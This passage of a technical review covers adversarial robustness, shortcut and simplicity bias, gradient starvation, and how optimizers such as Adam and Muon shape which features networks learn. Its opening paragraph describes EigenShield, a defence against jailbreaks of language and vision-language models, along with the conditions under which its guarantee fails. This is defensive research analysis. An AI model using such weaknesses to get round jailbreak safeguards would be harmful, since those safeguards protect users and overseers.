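Singh and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to future work. Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026) later used a similar idea in *EigenShield* to block jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to elicit harmful output. They project the embeddings of language and vision-language models onto selected eigenvectors. They report large reductions in successful attacks, but their guarantee holds only if the perturbation lies entirely outside the directions they keep. The CIFAR-10 results show that this condition can fail badly for standard image classifiers. In the *EigenShield* tests on two vision-language models, keeping more directions made attacks less successful, which is the opposite of what one would expect if deleting directions provided the protection.

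*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses image frequencies, rather than eigenvectors of the feature covariance, to defend CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Removing middle and high frequencies degraded the features of clean images smoothly but those of adversarial images sharply. The experiment connects fragility to fine image detail, but it does not test whether high-variance features are more robust.

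## Experiments with planted features and with other optimizers

In photographs, the features that vary most also tend to be smooth, large and easy to extract, so it is hard to tell which property makes a network learn them first. Several groups have therefore built datasets that let them vary how easy a feature is to learn without changing how well it predicts the label. Networks trained on these datasets often rely on a large or simple feature that an attacker can easily change, or that stops predicting the label in new data.

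Other experiments change the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, because some widely used optimizers favour high-variance directions much less than plain gradient descent does.

### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the correct label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated 100-dimensional inputs from two correlated features. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature usually less often. They multiplied each feature by an amplitude and added it to the input along its own random direction. Raising a feature's amplitude by a factor of 64 multiplies its variance within each class by 4,096 without changing how well it predicts the label.

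They measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. When the shortcut's amplitude was large enough relative to the core feature's, networks relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive, and one such network scored 0.53. For a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, an amplitude ratio of 64 was enough to produce this effect. At that setting, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut when both are on the same scale.

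Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear models had little. This fits the linear theory, in which variance affects how soon a weight reaches its final value but not the value itself. For very wide two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derived a bias from the tangent kernel. If feature i has amplitude αᵢ and its class averages lie at +μᵢ and −μᵢ before scaling, the network is biased towards the feature with the larger αᵢμᵢ. The derivation approximates the kernel by a polynomial and assumes little variation within each class. It predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

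For uncorrelated features, αᵢμᵢ is the average product of feature and label, the quantity called λ|a| in the linear analysis. In the exact Gaussian result, λ|a| also determines which directions are adversarially robust. In the example with an amplitude ratio of 64, the class averages lie about 66 units from their midpoint along the shortcut and 1.28 units along the core feature. An ℓ2 attacker would have to push a typical input about 52 times as far to flip the shortcut as to flip the core feature.

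The shortcut is therefore very robust to adversarial perturbations, but it fails when the data change. Hermann and colleagues tested robustness to such changes, using inputs on which the two features disagreed. The robustness score λa² can't predict the failure, because it uses only the alignment in the training data.

Experiments with images gave similar results. A ResNet-18 classified pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour related to the label. When the circle's availability, set by its size in pixels, was four times the square's, the network relied too much on the circle even when it was less predictive. In photographs of birds, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their type.

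### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easy to learn because the rule linking it to the label is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. In their main synthetic dataset, one of the 50 coordinates is linear, lying between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. Each of the other 49 consists of five slabs, which are intervals that alternate between the two classes. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly, but a slab coordinate needs a classifier with four linear pieces.

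Replacing some of each test input's coordinates with values from other inputs showed which coordinates a trained network used. Replacing the linear coordinate lowered the network's score for ranking positive examples above negative ones to 0.5, which is chance. Replacing all the slab coordinates left the score at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear coordinate learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

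An image version placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues tested adversarial robustness by computing single perturbations that fool a network on many inputs. In the synthetic data, 99.6% of the ℓ2 perturbation fell on the linear coordinate, and in the combined images, 99.3% fell on the digits. A perturbation of length 1 is enough to move any example across zero on the linear coordinate. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all d coordinates would withstand perturbations of order √d, because the attacker would have to change many coordinates at once.

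This case violates the premise that a feature's useful information is linear. If the slabs are symmetric about zero, a slab coordinate has zero linear correlation with the label and zero signal alignment. Its score λa² is then also zero, although a network could use the slabs to become much more robust. The theorems on clustered data showed the same limitation.

Simplicity can also matter more than variance. Shah and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network relies almost entirely on a linear coordinate when the data also contain a three-slab coordinate and noise. They state that this still holds when the gap between the classes is much smaller on the linear coordinate than on the slab coordinate. The linear coordinate then has less variance and is easier to attack.

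In another experiment, the linear coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. The other coordinates had seven slabs each and were still perfectly predictive. Even after a search over learning rates and other settings, the networks ignored the slabs and reached only 94% to 95% test accuracy. Adversarial training improved robustness somewhat on these datasets, but the networks still didn't use the complex features.

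### Gradient starvation

The choice of loss may partly explain why a network stops learning after it finds one good feature. With squared error, a linear model reduces its error along each eigenvector independently. With cross-entropy, an example contributes less to the gradient as the model classifies it correctly with more confidence. For two classes, the contribution is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the output multiplied by the correct label of +1 or −1. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once one feature has made the model confident about an example, that example contributes little to learning any other feature.

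This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two interacting features of unequal strength in the kernel regime, when the network is trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights.

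They illustrated the effect with points in two dimensions. When no straight line separated the classes, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network then learned a boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate and lay very close to the data, so small perturbations could push points across it. Longer training, batch normalisation and the Adam optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

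As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the outputs from growing so large that the gradient vanishes. The table gives accuracy with and without the output penalty. For CIFAR, the attack is PGD with a size of 0.05.

| Data and test | Sense of robustness | Without output penalty | With output penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
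| CIFAR-10, no attack | None | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | Adversarial | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | Adversarial | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, colour link reversed | Changed data | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour, worst group | Changed data | 40.35% | 83.24% |

The CIFAR-10 attack was probably mild, since the undefended network kept 30.1% accuracy. The standard network that Singh and colleagues tested kept about 1% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (0.031). The penalty also changes the loss that PGD uses, so part of the gain could come from a less effective attack.

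In the coloured digits, colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images, so its strong alignment with the label in training reversed in the test data. The output penalty did not stop the network from learning colour. On test images that showed only colour, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%. The network trained with the penalty did better on complete images because it had also learned the shapes of the digits.

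These gains on changed data depended on careful tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues chose settings for the coloured digits using the test environment and tuned four parameters for the hair-colour task. Average accuracy on that task fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

### Rescaling removes the variance ordering

In all these experiments, the optimizer could affect which features the network learned first. In the linear model with squared error, the gradient is Σ(b − β), where b holds the current weights and β the fully trained ones. The matrix Σ is also the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. A preconditioned optimizer multiplies the gradient by another matrix P before taking a step:

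b⁽ᵗ⁾ = b⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − ηPΣ(b⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − β)

If P = Σᵖ, each step multiplies the gap along a direction with variance λ by 1 − ηλ¹⁺ᵖ. Plain gradient descent has p = 0. With p = −1, the optimizer divides the gradient by the curvature, so λ cancels and it learns every direction at the same speed. The table shows how much of each final weight the optimizer has learned after ten steps with η = 0.1, for the earlier cloud with variances 4 and 0.25.

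| Power p | Variance 4 | Variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient descent) | 99% | 22% |
| −1/2 | 89% | 40% |
| −1 (inverse curvature) | 65% | 65% |
| −2 | 22% | 99% |

In the worked example with Δ = 1, gradient descent benefited from early stopping, but this benefit disappears when the features are not learned in order. With p = −1, all weights grow in proportion and the adversarial error falls steadily to 2.00 at convergence, so stopping early can only leave it higher. Both methods reach the same final weights because this loss has only one minimum.

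In networks, the power can also change which features the trained model uses. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) proves that raising the power makes a single ReLU neuron more sensitive to high-variance directions, although every power reaches the same final loss. When the test data differed from the training data, the best power emphasised directions with the same variance as the features that stayed predictive, so emphasising high-variance directions helped only when those features had high variance.

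*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) compares gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by an estimate of inverse curvature, for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Gradient descent generalises better when labels are clean or the signal lies along high-variance directions. Natural gradient descent can do better when labels are noisy or the signal lies elsewhere. The comparison covers only ordinary test error, not error under attack.

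### Robustness guarantees for linear classifiers

When many classifiers fit the training data perfectly, the optimizer determines which one training converges toward. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined two known results in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* to show how the choice of optimizer affects adversarial robustness. They studied linear classifiers trained with exponential loss on linearly separable data.

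They compared three optimizers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, sign descent changes every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. In the long run, gradient descent approaches the classifier that withstands the largest ℓ2 perturbations of the training points. Sign descent does the same for ℓ1 perturbations, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, and coordinate descent does so for ℓ∞ perturbations.

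An ℓ∞ attack of radius Δ can change a linear output by up to Δ times the sum of the absolute weights. Coordinate descent keeps this sum small by using few weights. An ℓ1 attack is strongest when it changes only the input with the largest absolute weight, so spreading the weight evenly across inputs is safer.

For example, suppose the training data contain only the positive example (2, 1) and the negative example (−2, −1). The table gives the perturbation size at which each optimizer's classifier begins to fail. These figures follow from the theorem, but the paper does not report them.

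| Optimizer | Weights, up to scale | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sign descent gives the two coordinates equal weight, although the second varies less. This makes it the most robust to ℓ1 attacks but the least robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Simulations by Faghri and colleagues agreed with the theory, and the differences between optimizers grew as the ratio of dimensions to examples increased.

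The guarantee covers only the training points, so a spurious feature that separates the training classes by a wide margin still counts as robust. The result also describes the end of training, so it doesn't depend on the order in which the classifier learned its features.

### Adam and planted features

Adam, a common optimizer for deep networks, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Adam's first step matches a step of sign descent. Parameters with small gradients therefore move much faster than they would under gradient descent. The rescaling applies to individual parameters, not to eigenvectors, so it doesn't exactly remove the variance ordering.

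Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied how the choice of optimizer affects which features two-layer ReLU networks learn. In their main synthetic dataset, the negative class forms one cluster on the left and the positive class forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A classifier can be fairly accurate using only the horizontal coordinate, but the best boundary uses both. They proved that gradient descent with very small steps learns only the horizontal coordinate, while sign descent learns both. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss instead of cross-entropy. In simulations with finite data and cross-entropy, Adam also learned a bent boundary close to the best one.

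They then planted a coloured patch in MNIST images, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. On test images with the colours swapped, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, was 66.6% accurate, while one trained with Adam was 86% accurate. The Adam network's training examples also generally lay further from its decision boundary, which would favour adversarial robustness, but this measurement did not use attacked images.

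Adam had a smaller advantage over SGD on images that combined digits with photographs of cars and trucks. The digit agreed with the label in 95% of training images, and the photograph always did. Adam reduced the reliance on digits, but its accuracy in the worst-performing group of test images was still only 14.17%, compared with 0.81% for SGD.

This result may be consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that simplicity bias persists across several optimizers. In their data, the digits predicted every training label, so a network could fit all the examples without using the photographs. In Vasudeva and colleagues' data, a network could fit the remaining 5% of examples only by using the photographs or memorising those examples.

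### Muon and spectral descent

Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. The gradient of a weight matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V contain paired output and input directions and S contains the strength of each pair. Muon replaces the gradient with approximately UVᵀ, so the weights move equally fast along every pair with non-zero strength. Spectral descent is a simplified version that uses exactly UVᵀ and no momentum.

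*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), by Vasudeva and co-authors, shows that spectral descent learns all principal components of a dataset with imbalanced classes at the same rate, whereas gradient descent learns the dominant ones first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath explain the learning order in two-layer linear networks. Under spectral descent, both layers' weights for a mode of strength s grow at a constant rate, so their product grows as the square of time and reaches s after a time proportional to √s. All modes start together, and the weakest finishes first. A mode of strength 4 takes 71% as long to learn as one of strength 8, whereas under gradient descent it takes twice as long.

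To test the effect of this order, they added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a different place for each digit, so that both the pixel and the handwriting predicted the label. At the original brightness, a convolutional network trained with SGD relied mainly on the handwriting, while one trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the result reversed because SGD learned the pixel first.

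The experiment shows that neither optimizer is always better at ignoring a spurious feature. SGD does well when the useful feature is stronger, and Muon does better when the spurious one is stronger. The tests measure performance on changed data. At the original brightness of 1, an attacker would need an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.71 to make another digit's location as bright as the correct one, more than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5. The pixel is fairly robust to small perturbations but useless in images that lack it.

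Muon's advantages also vary in ordinary training. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, a common version of Adam, on a small language model, but that AdamW did better on a small image transformer.

### Optimizers under adversarial attack

Older studies compared optimizers on adversarial robustness. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) constructed a linear problem in which SGD finds a solution more robust to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks than the one found by adaptive methods such as Adam. This proves that adaptive methods can reduce robustness, but not that they usually do. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) found that, for networks in practice, the choice of optimizer affected robustness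 more than it affected ordinary test accuracy.

The planted-feature experiments with Adam and Muon did not include attacks. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) measured the accuracy under attack of networks trained on perturbed inputs. In one comparison, the network trained with SGD correctly classified 20.17% of test images under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at its best point in training, compared with 16.21% for the network trained with Muon. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 7.76% and 2.50%.

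Muon therefore did not prevent robust overfitting. If Muon also evens out learning speeds in these networks, robust overfitting can't simply be the result of gradient descent learning low-variance directions last.
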